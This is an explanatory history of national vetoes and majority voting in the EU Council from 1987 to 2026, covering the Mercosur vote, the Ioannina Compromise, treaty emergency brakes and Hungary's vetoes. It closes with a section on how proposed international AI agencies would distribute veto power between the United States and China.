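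### Who can call a vote

Under the Act, the Council's own rules of procedure determined how a vote was started. The Council changed these rules on 20 July 1987 in its *Amendment of the Council's Rules of procedure* (1987). According to a later edition of the rules, published by CVCE, the president could still call a vote on his own initiative, but now also had to open one if any Council member or the Commission asked for it and a majority of the Council's members agreed.

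By 1987 the Community had twelve members, so a simple majority of seven governments could force a vote. The proposal itself might still need a qualified majority to pass. Seven small states could therefore force a vote without having enough votes between them to pass the proposal.

The rule let a majority of the Council's members make the president call a vote, which removed one of the protections that earlier claims had relied on. In July 1978 the German chair had spared Britain a vote, and under the new rule a majority could have insisted on one. But the rule would not have defeated the German claim of 1985, because it did not oblige any government to support a proposal. In that case the chair did call a vote, and six governments refused to take part.

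## Governments outvoted on interests they called vital, 1987 to 2026

British and French ministers continued to assure their parliaments that the veto had survived. In April 1986, when the House of Commons was considering the bill to ratify the Single European Act, Howe told MPs that the Act left the Luxembourg Compromise untouched. In 1992 Pierre Bérégovoy, the French prime minister, gave the National Assembly a similar assurance during the debates on the Maastricht Treaty. Both men were asking their parliaments to accept more majority voting, and the assurance made that easier. But neither could promise that enough other governments would refuse to vote, and whether enough refused had decided the outcome in 1982 and 1985.

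### Claims and threats after the Single European Act

Greece reportedly made the last formal claim of a vital interest in 1988, in a dispute over the special exchange rate at which the Community converted its farm prices into drachmas. This claim is less well documented than the British and German ones, and it is unclear what Greece gained from it.

Britain had a better opportunity to invoke the Compromise a few years later, when the Commission proposed limits on working hours. The British government thought employment law should stay national, but the Commission proposed the limits as a health and safety measure, which allowed a majority vote. Britain bargained instead of invoking the Compromise, and obtained a clause that let individual workers agree to exceed the 48-hour week. It abstained when the Council adopted the directive in November 1993, then asked the Court of Justice to annul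 it. In 1996 the Court upheld almost all of the directive.

The British objection concerned the proposal itself, so it would have met the test of relevance that Britain had failed in 1982. But Britain had only 10 of the Council's 76 votes, and a blocking minority needed 23. The other eleven governments had already agreed at Maastricht to make social policy without Britain, so few of them were likely to support a British veto. If Britain had invoked the compromise, it would probably have failed, and a second open defeat would have made the veto harder to use on other proposals.

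France came closer to using the veto in 1993. In November 1992 the Commission and the United States had reached the Blair House agreement on farm trade, which limited subsidised exports. Bérégovoy threatened to block it, as did the government of Édouard Balladur, which took office the following March. France also had 10 votes, but it found an ally in the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, who said in August that Germany had difficulties with the deal too. In September the ministers sent the Commission back to Washington. The Americans agreed in December to spread the cuts differently, so that the Community could export more subsidised grain in the early years. The Council then accepted the wider world trade agreement by consensus.

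France therefore won a real change without making a formal claim. Its threat worked partly because Germany wanted to avoid a breach with France, and partly because the other governments wanted the world trade agreement and were not sure they could get it over French opposition.

### The relocation vote of 2015

On 22 September 2015 the Council voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers, mainly from Italy and Greece, to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the Court of Justice, arguing among other things that the heads of government had promised in June to settle the matter by consensus. The Court dismissed the case in 2017, holding that the leaders' conclusions could not change the voting rule in the treaty. In the 1988 hormones case, it had reasoned similarly about the Council's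 own practice.

Refusing to comply worked better than going to court. Of the outvoted states, Hungary took nobody under the 2015 scheme and the Czech Republic took only a handful of people. Poland had voted in favour, but a new government took office that autumn and it took nobody either. The Court ruled in 2020 that all three had broken the law, but by then the scheme had expired. Couve had warned in 1966 that a majority could adopt a decision without being able to make a determined government carry it out, and this happened after the 2015 vote. Marjolin had expected the Community to break up in such a case, but the Union did not.

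### How the Mercosur agreement came to a majority vote

The clearest recent test again concerned France and its farmers. In 1999 the Union began negotiating with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, four members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur. European carmakers and machinery firms stood to gain from lower tariffs, while French producers of beef, poultry and sugar feared cheaper imports.

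For most of the Mercosur negotiations, every member state expected to have a formal veto. The French Sénat's *Saisir la Cour de justice de l’UE pour empêcher la ratification* (2025) explains that the Council's original mandate was for an association agreement, which requires unanimity in the Council and ratification by every national parliament. In 2018 the Council confirmed that the agreement would need national ratification.

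On 3 September 2025 the Commission presented two texts instead of one. The partnership agreement covers political cooperation as well as trade, and all 27 member states must still ratify it. The interim trade agreement contains only the trade provisions, on which the Union alone has the power to act. It needs a qualified majority in the Council and the consent of the European Parliament, and it applies until the partnership agreement replaces it. The Council could also approve the partnership agreement by qualified majority, because the Commission had called it a partnership rather than an association.

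*The Mercosur deal tests Europe's geoeconomic ambition*, published by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, explains that national ratifications had delayed earlier trade deals and the Commission wanted to avoid this with Mercosur. The Commission chose a legal basis that did not require unanimity, so France lost its formal veto before the Council had discussed whether any vital interest was at stake. French senators thought the Commission had exceeded its mandate. Ministers had made the opposite choice in the 1970s, when they moved farm tariffs to a treaty article that required unanimity so that no government could be outvoted.

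From December 2024 France tried to form a blocking minority with Italy, Poland, Hungary, Austria, Ireland and Romania. It also set three conditions for its support: an effective safeguard against surges in farm imports, rules to keep out food produced with pesticides or feed banned in Europe, and stricter health checks on imports.

The Commission made concessions to stop the minority from forming. In October 2025 it proposed to monitor 23 sensitive products, including beef, poultry and sugar. It would automatically open an investigation if, over a year, imports of one of these products rose by 10 per cent or their average price fell by 10 per cent, provided the imports were at least 10 per cent cheaper than the European product. If the investigation confirmed serious harm, the Union could bring back the old duties. The Sénat committee was unimpressed, because the proposal governed only how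 the Commission would use a safeguard that had been in the text since 2019.

On 14 December the French government asked to postpone the vote. Two days later the trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told senators that the conditions for any vote were not met, according to the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025). Olivier Cadic, a senator who supported the agreement, objected that his colleagues were demanding a national veto that France did not legally have. Another senator, Ludovic Haye, used language close to that of 1966 when he said that the founders of Europe had not meant to force a state to accept agreements contrary to its "essential interests". But the Senate did not mention the Luxembourg Compromise in the resolution it adopted that day, which asked the government to oppose the agreement and seek the opinion of the Court of Justice.

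On 18 December EU leaders postponed signing the Mercosur trade deal until January (DW, *EU delays signing Mercosur free trade deal, again*, 2025). The more likely explanation is that supporters did not yet have the votes, because Italy was still opposed, although the delay resembles the one Britain obtained over fisheries in 1978.

### The arithmetic of 9 January 2026

Under the current rule, a Commission proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. A blocking minority on population must include at least four states, so that three large ones cannot stop a decision by themselves. An abstention still has the same effect as a vote against.

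On 9 January 2026, 21 states supported signing the agreement. Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland opposed it and Belgium abstained, according to Reuters' *EU states back record South America trade deal after 25 years* (2026). The supporters had six more states than they needed, so only the population threshold could have stopped them.

The Union had about 450 million people in January 2025. The five opponents had 129.5 million of them, or about 29 per cent: about 69 million in France, 36.5 million in Poland, 9.5 million in Hungary, 9 million in Austria and 5.5 million in Ireland. Belgium, with 12 million, did not vote in favour either, which brought the share to about 31 per cent. The opponents needed more than 35 per cent to block the agreement. The table compares this result with the outcome if Romania, with 19 million people, or Italy, with 59 million, had not supported the agreement.

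| States not in favour | Share of population not in favour | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five opponents and Belgium (the actual vote) | 31% | 69% | approved |
| The same six and Romania | 36% | 64% | blocked |
| The same six and Italy | 45% | 55% | blocked |
| The five opponents and Italy, with Belgium in favour | 42% | 58% | blocked |

Italy could therefore decide the result by itself. Collectif Stop TAFTA (2025), a French campaign group, had used the Council's voting calculator in November to show that an abstention by Romania would also be enough to block the agreement if the other governments voted as expected. Corlin therefore slightly overstates the case in *Mercosur*, a Euronews article, by writing that France needed Italian support to block it. France had counted Italy and Romania among its allies but lost both.

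Reuters reports that Italy moved from a no in December to a yes in January. By then, according to Corlin, it had secured early access to €45 billion of farm funds and a freeze of the Union's carbon border tax on fertilisers. She adds that Italy had obtained all the guarantees France had been pressing for. French farmers may also benefit from some of these concessions, but the decisive ones went to Italy, whose vote was still open.

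France also needs more allies to block a decision than it did in 1966. In the Community of six, France could be outvoted only if it stood alone or with Luxembourg. In the 2026 vote it lost even though four other states voted with it and a fifth abstained.

### Did anyone invoke the Compromise?

The governments confirmed their votes in writing, and France and Hungary attached statements. A member of the European Parliament asked to see them, and the Council of the European Union's *Public access to documents* (2026) contains the correspondence. The Council released the Hungarian statement. In a letter, the member described it as raising concerns about the health effects of genetically modified products and about the competitiveness of European farmers.

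On 29 May 2026 the Council refused to release the French statement, saying that disclosure could harm relations with the Mercosur countries. It said only that France had given its main reasons for opposing the signature and had pointed to the challenges the agreements posed for the Union. In June the member asked the Council to reconsider, noting that France had already explained its objections in public. While the French text remains secret, nobody outside the governments can rule out that it mentions the Compromise.

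The other evidence suggests that France did not try to use it. On 8 January President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would vote against the agreement. He called it "an agreement from another age" and promised to keep fighting for the commitments France had obtained (European Newsroom, 2026). Announcing how France would vote meant accepting that a vote would take place. In 1985, by contrast, Germany and the five governments that supported its claim had refused to take part in the vote.

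The use of a written vote also suggests that France did not invoke the Compromise. Britain won the hormones case because the Council had voted in writing without the consent of every member. If the Council still needed that consent in January 2026, France must have agreed to the written procedure. Reuters, Corlin and the Centre for European Reform report no claim under the Compromise in their accounts of the vote.

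A claim of vital interest would have been relevant to the proposal, since France objected to the farm imports that the agreement would allow. It is more doubtful that the interest was vital. The agreement lets in 99,000 tonnes of beef a year at a reduced duty of 7.5 per cent, which the Centre for European Reform puts at about 1 per cent of the beef the Union eats. The Sénat committee answered that most of this would be expensive cuts from the loin, and that the quota equalled about a quarter of European production of those cuts. Macron himself said in February that the effect on farming would be less dramatic than some feared (Krpata, 2026, *Entrée en vigueur de l’accord UE-Mercosur*).

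Domestic politics also strongly influenced France's position. Farmers were blocking roads, and opposition parties were preparing motions of no confidence. A diplomat told Corlin that France thanked the Commission for its concessions on the day of the vote but cited political reasons for its continued opposition. The 1966 text would not have excluded such a motive.

Invoking the compromise would still have failed without more partners. Six governments had been enough to stop the German price cut in 1985, but in 2026 six withheld their support and the agreement passed. It would have passed even if all six had refused to vote on principle, because the other 21 met both thresholds.

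### From the vote to provisional application

The Union and the four Mercosur countries signed the agreement in Asunción, Paraguay, on 17 January 2026. France's agriculture minister, Annie Genevard, had already promised to continue the fight in the European Parliament. On 21 January a narrow majority of the Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the treaties. The French government had declined to make such a request in December. Forissier told senators then that a request was neither necessary nor urgent and would not stop the Council from voting.

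The main legal question is whether the Commission was entitled to split the agreement. If the Court decides it was not, the agreement cannot enter into force in its present form, and member states might recover the formal veto they lost in September 2025. The Centre for European Reform estimated that the case could delay ratification by up to two years.

The treaties allow the Union to apply a trade agreement provisionally before ratification, and it did so without waiting for the ruling. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called for this on the day of the Parliament's vote. The Commission began the process on 27 February despite French opposition, according to the opinion article *Mercosur* (Santi, 2026), and the trade provisions have applied since 1 May, according to Krpata. The Union had still not ratified the agreement in July, when Uruguay urged it to do so or lose South America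 to China (Euronews, *Ratifiez Mercosur ou laissez la Chine gagner l’Amérique du Sud*, 2026).

France's opposition did not prevent the signature or delay the tariff cuts for long. Only the Court or the Parliament could still stop the agreement, and France has no veto there either.

### Why ministers still mostly decide by consensus

Votes like this one remain unusual. Counts of the Council's published votes since 2009 generally find that between two thirds and four fifths of laws that need only a majority pass with no votes against. The share depends on the period and on whether abstentions count as opposition.

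A government that votes for a proposal may have opposed it at first. Ministers and their ambassadors know roughly who supports a proposal long before the chair asks for a decision. A government that sees it will lose can vote against and get nothing, or offer its support in return for a change. It has the most bargaining power while its vote might still affect the result. In the Mercosur negotiations, the Commission made its offers on safeguards and farm money while a blocking minority was still possible, and France could expect little more once Italy had changed sides.

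The majority has its own reasons to make concessions for a wider agreement. National administrations have to apply most of what the Council adopts, and the relocation scheme showed how badly that can go when outvoted states resist. Ministers also still do each other favours, as they did in the 1970s, but a minister who refuses every offer can no longer rely on the chair to avoid calling a vote.

France voted against the Mercosur agreement after obtaining several concessions. The concessions still helped the Commission, because they also made it easier for Italy to accept the agreement. By voting no, Macron could show French farmers that he had opposed it to the end.

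### When did the Compromise end?

Writers and politicians have dated the end of the Compromise differently. Golub and Ovádek treat the Paris summit of December 1974 as a renunciation, but Britain made its fisheries claim in 1978. Peter Walker told the British Parliament in May 1982 that seven countries had destroyed the Compromise, but Germany used it successfully in 1985. Others prefer 1987, the year of the Single European Act and the new rule on calling votes. Anthony Teasdale declared the Compromise dead in the title of a 1993 article, and France used it that same year to threaten the farm deal with the United States. The title of a 2017 legal article described the veto as "not dead yet".

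Writers date the end of the veto differently partly because they mean different things by it. If it was a government's right to have its claim accepted without question, it ended in 1982. If it was a practice that could still stop a decision when enough partners agreed, it lasted at least until 1985, and until 1988 if the Greek claim succeeded. As a threat that could change what the Council did, it was still effective in 1993. Because the Compromise was never law, it does not have to be repealed, and a government could in theory revive it at any meeting. Van Middelaar sees the Compromise as the start of Europe's political order rather than of a blockade, so in his view a long period without claims need not mean that it has ended.

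The early 1990s are the most defensible date for the end of the veto in practice. After the farm-trade dispute of 1993, there is no well-documented case of a government changing a decision by appealing to the Compromise. By 2026 France, which had originally demanded the veto, was seeking enough votes to protect its farmers.

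## Written substitutes for the veto, 1994 to 2026

As the unwritten veto lost its force, governments wrote parts of it into the Union's rules. Some require the Council to keep negotiating with a large minority before it votes, which is close to what the Five had accepted in 1966. Others, known as emergency brakes, let a single state stop a vote, as France had wanted.

### The quarrel over 23 votes

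In early 1994 the Union expected to admit Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Its twelve members had 76 votes in the Council and a proposal needed 54 to pass, so 23 votes could block it. The four new members would bring the total to 90. If the number needed to pass had stayed at 54, opponents would have needed 37 votes to block a proposal, so the governments had to raise the threshold. Most of them wanted 64, which would put the blocking minority at 27. Britain and Spain wanted to keep it at 23.

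*Mr Major's Commons Statement on Qualified Majority Voting* (1994) records a debate about the size of the blocking minority. John Hume, a Northern Irish member, pointed out that 23 votes out of 76 and 27 out of 90 were both about 30 per cent. John Major, the prime minister, replied that population was what mattered. When Britain joined, he said, a blocking minority represented 30 per cent of the Community's people, and 27 votes would now represent more than 40 per cent. Small states had more votes per head than large ones, so each small state that joined reduced the large members' weight. Major also resented the working time directive and similar social laws.

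The foreign ministers settled the matter on 26 and 27 March at Ioannina, in Greece. The threshold rose to 64 of 90 votes, but the *Council Decision concerning the taking of decisions by qualified majority* (1994) required the Council to keep negotiating if governments with 23 to 26 votes said they would oppose a measure. It had to do all in its power to find, "within a reasonable time", a solution that could win at least 68 votes. That would leave at most 22 votes against, too few to block a measure under the old rule.

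Norwegians then voted against joining, and the Council adjusted the figures from 1 January 1995, as a minister explained in Hansard (1994).

| Members | Total votes | Needed to pass | Needed to block | Opposition that triggered further talks | Support to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (before 1995) | 76 | 54 | 23 | none | none |
| 16 (planned) | 90 | 64 | 27 | 23 to 26 | 68 |
| 15 (from 1995) | 87 | 62 | 26 | 23 to 25 | 65 |

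The "reasonable time" came from the 1966 text, and one of Major's MPs congratulated him on modernising the Luxembourg Compromise. European Voice (1995), a Brussels weekly, wrote that the new rule was meant for cases of particular national interest, but the rule itself did not mention national interests. Opponents only needed enough votes, and no state could use the rule alone, since even the largest had only ten votes.

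Major told Parliament that the duty was legally binding, had no time limit and could go before the Court of Justice. If the other members ignored it, he would consider a legal challenge or invoking the Luxembourg Compromise itself. John Smith, the Labour leader, asked whether a simple majority could end the delay, after which it would take 27 votes to block a measure. This was the decision's weak point, because it required the president to respect the Council's rules of procedure, and since 1987 those rules had let a majority of members force a vote. After the hormones judgment, a Council decision could hardly have raised the treaty's voting threshold either. At most, the Court might have annulled a vote that the Council took without seriously looking for a compromise.

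A Council official told The Independent that he expected little practical effect, because ministers already tried hard not to isolate anyone. Major conceded that a blocking minority of 27 suited Britain better on farm policy, where it wanted reforms that others might block.

### One use, and a successor

Douglas Hogg, the British agriculture minister, invoked the Ioannina Compromise for the first time at the farm Council of 24 and 25 October 1995. The Commission had proposed letting governments compensate farmers who lost income when other members' currencies fell. According to Hansard (1995), Britain, Italy and Sweden opposed the plan with 24 votes, two short of a blocking minority. An article in European Voice (1995) describes "temporary chaos" when Hogg tried to delay the decision.

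The ministers amended the proposal and adopted it at the same meeting. Britain abstained and Italy voted against, according to the European Parliament's *National aid granted in compensation for losses of agricultural income*. That left 67 votes in favour, two more than the compromise's target of 65. Sweden had evidently accepted the new text. Hogg failed to stop the aid, but the compromise entitled him only to a further search for agreement. DW later reported experts as saying that the only attempt to use the compromise had failed.

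The governments agreed that the Ioannina Compromise would last until they next amended the treaties, according to the *Commission press release on the Ioannina Declaration* (1994). They extended it in 1997, and the Treaty of Nice ended it in February 2003, according to dizie.eu's *Compromesso di Ioannina*.

Poland revived the idea in 2007, during the negotiations on the Lisbon Treaty. Because it stood to lose voting weight under the new double majority, it asked for a binding mechanism that could delay a decision for two years. It obtained the mechanism, but the *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009), still in force as Decision 2009/857, again refers only to a reasonable time. A protocol to the treaty prevents the Council from considering any change to the decision until the heads of government have discussed it and reached consensus.

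The successor is much easier to trigger. In 1995 opponents needed 23 votes, 88 per cent of the 26 that made a blocking minority. Since April 2017 they have needed 55 per cent of a blocking minority, counted in states or in population. Blocking a Commission proposal takes thirteen of the 27 states, or at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. Eight states, or a smaller group with a little over 19 per cent of the population, can demand further talks. The five opponents of the Mercosur agreement, with 29 per cent of the population, could have demanded such talks, but the other states would still have been free to vote after a reasonable time.

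### The brake in foreign policy

The Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997, went further in the direction France had wanted. It let the Council decide some foreign policy questions by qualified majority, mainly when carrying out a strategy or action all members had already agreed on. In return, it gave every state a way to stop the vote.

A minister had to declare that the government intended to oppose the decision for "important and stated reasons of national policy". The Council then could not vote. The other members could, by qualified majority, send the question to the heads of government, who had to decide unanimously. The treaty set no deadline and gave nobody the power to reject the reasons, and the Court of Justice had no jurisdiction over foreign policy.

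The objecting state therefore needed no allies, whereas Britain in 1982 had depended on other governments refusing to vote. France had argued that year against allowing vetoes on measures that implemented an agreed policy, but the clause covered exactly those measures.

The Lisbon Treaty moved the clause to Article 31(2) of the Treaty on European Union in 2009. A state's reasons for objecting must now be "vital" rather than "important", and the High Representative, who runs the Union's foreign policy, must look for a solution the state can accept before the Council can refer the question to the European Council. The state still judges its own reasons, so the stricter wording mainly makes a weak claim more embarrassing. The requirement to state those reasons resembles the duty to explain that Britain proposed in 1985, but without the special procedure. Decisions with military or defence implications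 remain outside majority voting.

### The brakes in social security and criminal law

The Lisbon Treaty also introduced brakes for subjects where governments gave up a formal veto over legislation. Article 48 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union deals with the social security of people who move between member states, a subject on Douglas Hurd's 1982 list of unanimous decisions. Any state can now stop a draft law by declaring that the law would affect important aspects of its social security system, such as scope or cost, or upset the system's financial balance.

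The legislative procedure then stops, and the heads of government have four months to discuss the draft. They can send it back to the Council, which resumes work and may vote. If they do nothing, or ask the Commission for a new proposal, the draft falls. This default favours the objecting state, because heads of government normally act by consensus and its leader can refuse to send the draft back and wait for the four months to run out.

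Articles 82 and 83 cover minimum rules on criminal procedure and on the definition and punishment of serious cross-border crimes. A state can use the brake if it considers that a draft directive would affect "fundamental aspects" of its criminal justice system. The heads of government again have four months and need consensus to send the draft back. If they disagree, nine or more states that want to adopt the directive among themselves can notify the Union's institutions and are then automatically authorised to proceed.

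Suppose the Commission proposes a minimum prison sentence for hacking into power stations, and one government objects that its courts must be free to impose any sentence. That government can keep the rule out of its own law, but it cannot stop nine others that want the rule from adopting it in theirs.

| Rule | Who may object | Grounds | Who reviews the claim | Time limit | Can the others go ahead? |
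|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg Compromise, 1966 | any member | "very important interests" | nobody named | "a reasonable time" | by majority vote, according to the Five; no, according to France |
| Amsterdam clause, 1997 | any member | "important and stated reasons of national policy" | heads of government, if a qualified majority asks them | none | no |
| Article 31(2), since 2009 | any member | "vital and stated reasons of national policy" | High Representative mediates, then heads of government as before | none | only if all members authorise it |
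| Article 48 | any member | important aspects or financial balance of its social security system | heads of government | four months | perhaps, after a separate authorisation |
| Articles 82 and 83 | any member | fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system | heads of government | four months | yes, if at least nine want to |

No government seems to have formally used any of these brakes. They can still matter, because a minister who mentions one early in a negotiation may get the draft changed and never need it. In foreign policy, a simpler explanation is also that the Council rarely votes by majority even where it may, so there are few votes to block.

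The Court of Justice is now considering the limits of majority voting under Article 31(2). *Eleven governments recognise the veto problem* (2026), by the Union of European Federalists, which campaigns for a federal Europe, refers to a case in which the European Parliament is seeking wider use of majority voting.

### Going ahead without the objector

In criminal law, the nine states can proceed through a special form of enhanced cooperation, which lets a group of members use the Union's institutions to make rules that bind only themselves. The Council of the EU's *Enhanced cooperation* (2026) describes it as a way forward when the whole Union cannot agree "within a reasonable period".

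The 1997 treaty let any state block authorisation of this route too, for important and stated reasons of national policy. The Treaty of Nice removed that power outside foreign policy and left an objecting state the right to have the heads of government discuss the matter first. When Spain and Italy challenged a common patent that 25 other members wanted, the Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that states could cooperate in this way even on subjects that required unanimity.

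On 4 December 2026, justice ministers formally recorded that they could not agree on rules for recognising parenthood across borders. The Commission had proposed the rules in December 2022 because, by its estimate, about two million children might lose the legal tie to a parent for some purposes when their family crossed a border. Family law requires unanimity, but the Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026) explains that recording the failure allows a group of members to proceed.

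*EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the next steps. At least nine states must ask the Commission to propose an authorisation, which needs the European Parliament's consent and the Council's approval. The participating states then adopt the rules based on a new Commission proposal, and other states may join at any time.

Enhanced cooperation works for parenthood because nine countries can recognise one another's birth certificates whatever the rest do. It works less well where a state that stays out can undermine the policy, as a country that keeps trading with Russia can weaken sanctions. In foreign policy, the Council must authorise enhanced cooperation unanimously, so a state that has blocked a decision can also block enhanced cooperation on it.

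### Hungary's vetoes

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until April 2026, used the formal veto more aggressively than any other recent leader, but he did not always insist on it. In December 2023 he left the room while the other heads of government agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine, neither supporting the decision nor blocking it.

In early 2026 Orbán blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that he and the other EU leaders had agreed to, because of a dispute with Ukraine about the Druzhba oil pipeline. Liboreiro (2026), in *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*, calls the resulting crisis unprecedented. Hungary also held up the twentieth package of sanctions against Russia.

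The other governments had tried to work around him. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2026) lists a vote on 21 January about setting up the loan through enhanced cooperation. But the plan also needed a change to the rules of the Union's long-term budget, and because that change required unanimity, Hungary had a chance to block it.

As Britain had done in the 1982 dispute over farm prices, Hungary was blocking one decision to gain something on another. Unlike Britain, it had a formal veto, so the other governments could not outvote it.

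The Union of European Federalists (2026) argued in a letter to the European Parliament's constitutional committee that such a veto might nevertheless be illegal. The treaties oblige members to cooperate sincerely and help the Union reach its goals, and the Court of Justice forbids the abuse of rights. The Hungarian government had said openly that its objection concerned energy, not aid or sanctions. The letter also quoted António Costa, the president of the European Council, as saying that leaders who reach a consensus must deliver on it.

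Hungary's public explanation would make the motive easy to prove. The precedents in the letter are less helpful because none of them concerned a vote in the Council. In those cases the Court condemned governments for acting on their own outside the Union, for example when Sweden proposed an international ban on a chemical while the Union was still working out a common position. The group acknowledged that only the Court could settle the question.

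Orbán lost power before anyone tested the argument. By September the Union had paid Ukraine the first €8.47 billion of the loan, according to Kallas (2026) in *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)*. Vetoes continued after Orbán's defeat. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reports that Hungary under his successor, Péter Magyar, also blocked Ukraine's progress towards membership. In late August Slovenia blocked a joint statement criticising Israeli settlement plans in the West Bank.

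### The letter of September 2026

In early September, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden wrote to Kaja Kallas, the High Representative, asking for limits on vetoes in foreign policy. The eleven governments included all six that had argued over the veto in 1966 except Italy. France, which had defended the veto then, was now asking for restraint.

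The governments wanted members to respect the principle of sincere cooperation and to avoid linking a foreign policy decision to "substantially unrelated" matters. They also wanted more use of constructive abstention, under which a state that abstains need not apply the decision but accepts that it commits the Union. Cyprus abstained in this way in 2008, which let the Union send a police and justice mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognise. A decision fails if the states abstaining in this way make up a third of the members and a third of the population.

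The letter also proposed using the treaty's "passerelle" (footbridge) clause, which lets the heads of government move further foreign policy subjects to majority voting, one at a time. Each move requires their unanimous agreement, so Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* called any change unlikely in the short term.

Reports differ on the last request, that governments give proper reasons for an objection. In the draft that Euractiv saw, this applied to states using the brake in Article 31(2). Liboreiro says the eleven want "substantiated vital reasons" from any state that blocks a move to majority voting, a formal veto that the treaty lets governments use without explanation. Neither report mentions anyone who would judge the reasons, so a determined government would lose little by giving them.

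The foreign ministers discussed the ideas in Wicklow, Ireland, on 2 September, at an informal meeting that could not take decisions. *Unity versus unanimity* (Bonini, 2026) reports that the Spanish, French and Romanian ministers pressed for faster decisions and an end to the unanimity rule. After the meeting, Kallas recommended constructive abstention and other tools already in the treaties.

### Majority voting in accession talks

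The EU treaties require a unanimous Council and ratification by every member state to admit a new member, but they don't require unanimity for the many smaller steps on the way. *How to Overcome the Veto?*, an October 2026 article by Nikolaos Tzifakis for the Balkans policy group BiEPAG, points out that only the negotiating frameworks that the Council adopts for each candidate require unanimity at these steps. The Council could therefore change this rule without amending the treaties, but only unanimously.

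Tzifakis proposes a different rule for each kind of decision. Where the Council mainly checks whether a candidate has adopted the Union's laws, for example on the internal market or the environment, the Commission's recommendation would stand unless a qualified majority rejected it within 90 days. One government can now block such a step alone, but under this rule it would need at least fourteen allies. The Council could exempt a candidate from those laws only by a reinforced majority of 20 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the population. The same majority would decide the terms on farm subsidies and regional funds.

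The reinforced majority would also apply to the rule of law, minority rights, foreign policy and disputes between neighbours, but in these areas any state could invoke a brake modelled on Article 31(2). The heads of government would then decide by consensus.

By Tzifakis's own account, governments most often use their vetoes on these subjects. A government that now blocks Ukraine over minority rights could use the brake, then refuse its consent when the heads of government take up the matter. It would have to defend its reasons to them, which might deter a frivolous objection but not one popular at home. The proposal would do more to stop governments from holding up technical chapters over unrelated quarrels. Even there, an objector could wait and refuse to ratify the accession treaty.

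### Why small states want to keep the veto

Liboreiro writes that small members regard the veto as a last resort against the weight of larger ones. None of the three Baltic states signed the September letter. Germany has nearly 19 per cent of the Union's population and Estonia 0.3 per cent. Estonia's vote would seldom affect whether the states supporting a proposal represented 65 per cent of the population, but under unanimity it can block a decision as easily as Germany can.

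Outvoted states also lack some of the protections in foreign policy that they have elsewhere, because the Council can act without a Commission proposal and the Court of Justice still has very little jurisdiction. Opponents of majority voting add that it would weaken democratic legitimacy, since a national parliament cannot hold its minister responsible for a decision the minister voted against.

But small states also suffer from one another's vetoes. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, and its block on sanctions against Russia hurt the Baltic states, which border Russia, more than most members. Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg signed the letter, so size alone does not explain which states want to keep unanimity.

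The brake in Article 31(2) might reassure the other states, because a state could still stop a vote on a matter it considered vital. But it would have given the Union little protection against Orbán, who would only have had to call the pipeline a vital reason of national policy.

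## The voting power that AI agency proposals give the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

A veto in the European Communities usually left an existing law or price in place. In an international AI agency, a veto's effect would depend more on what the agency was deciding. The agency would have to set technical standards and limits, order inspections, decide whether a state had broken the rules, and adopt a budget. Proposals differ widely in how many of these decisions the United States or China could block alone.

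### What a veto would cost

Limits are the most complicated case. Suppose the agency bans any training run above a fixed amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Vetoing a higher limit keeps the stricter rule in force, but vetoing a lower one keeps a rule that weakens over time, because developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, and a limit of 10^24 would then allow it without any vote.

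A veto over inspections would protect military and commercial secrets, but it would also let a state that was cheating keep inspectors out. A veto over findings of breach would similarly let that state block a finding against itself. If developers need permission for each large training run, a veto would let a state stop a risky run, but also obstruct a rival's harmless projects. A veto over the budget could halt all the agency's work, unless the founding treaty let the previous year's budget continue.

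### A council of two

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a complete treaty to stop anyone from building AI far superior to humans until it is safe to do so. They think that could take decades. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at the outset would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, and appoint the Director-General of a technical body. Every "proactive" Council decision would require consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

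The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and inspectors from either country could refuse or demand changes. A French company planning a run of 10^23 operations would therefore need the consent of both governments, while France would have no vote because it would not have a seat on the Council.

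| Decision under the draft | What happens if the United States or China blocks it |
|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | the run cannot start |
| Raise the training limit | the stricter limit stays |
| Lower the training limit | an emergency cut by the Director-General lapses after thirty days, if not sooner |
| Order a challenge inspection | no inspection takes place |
| Find a state in breach | the Council cannot act against it |
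| Adopt the budget | there is no new budget |
| Amend the treaty | the text stays as it is |

The draft does not exclude an accused state from the decision on inspecting it, so China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspections under the convention need no approval and go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop them. The state facing inspection has no say in that vote. Scher and colleagues also compare their Council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which decides by majority.

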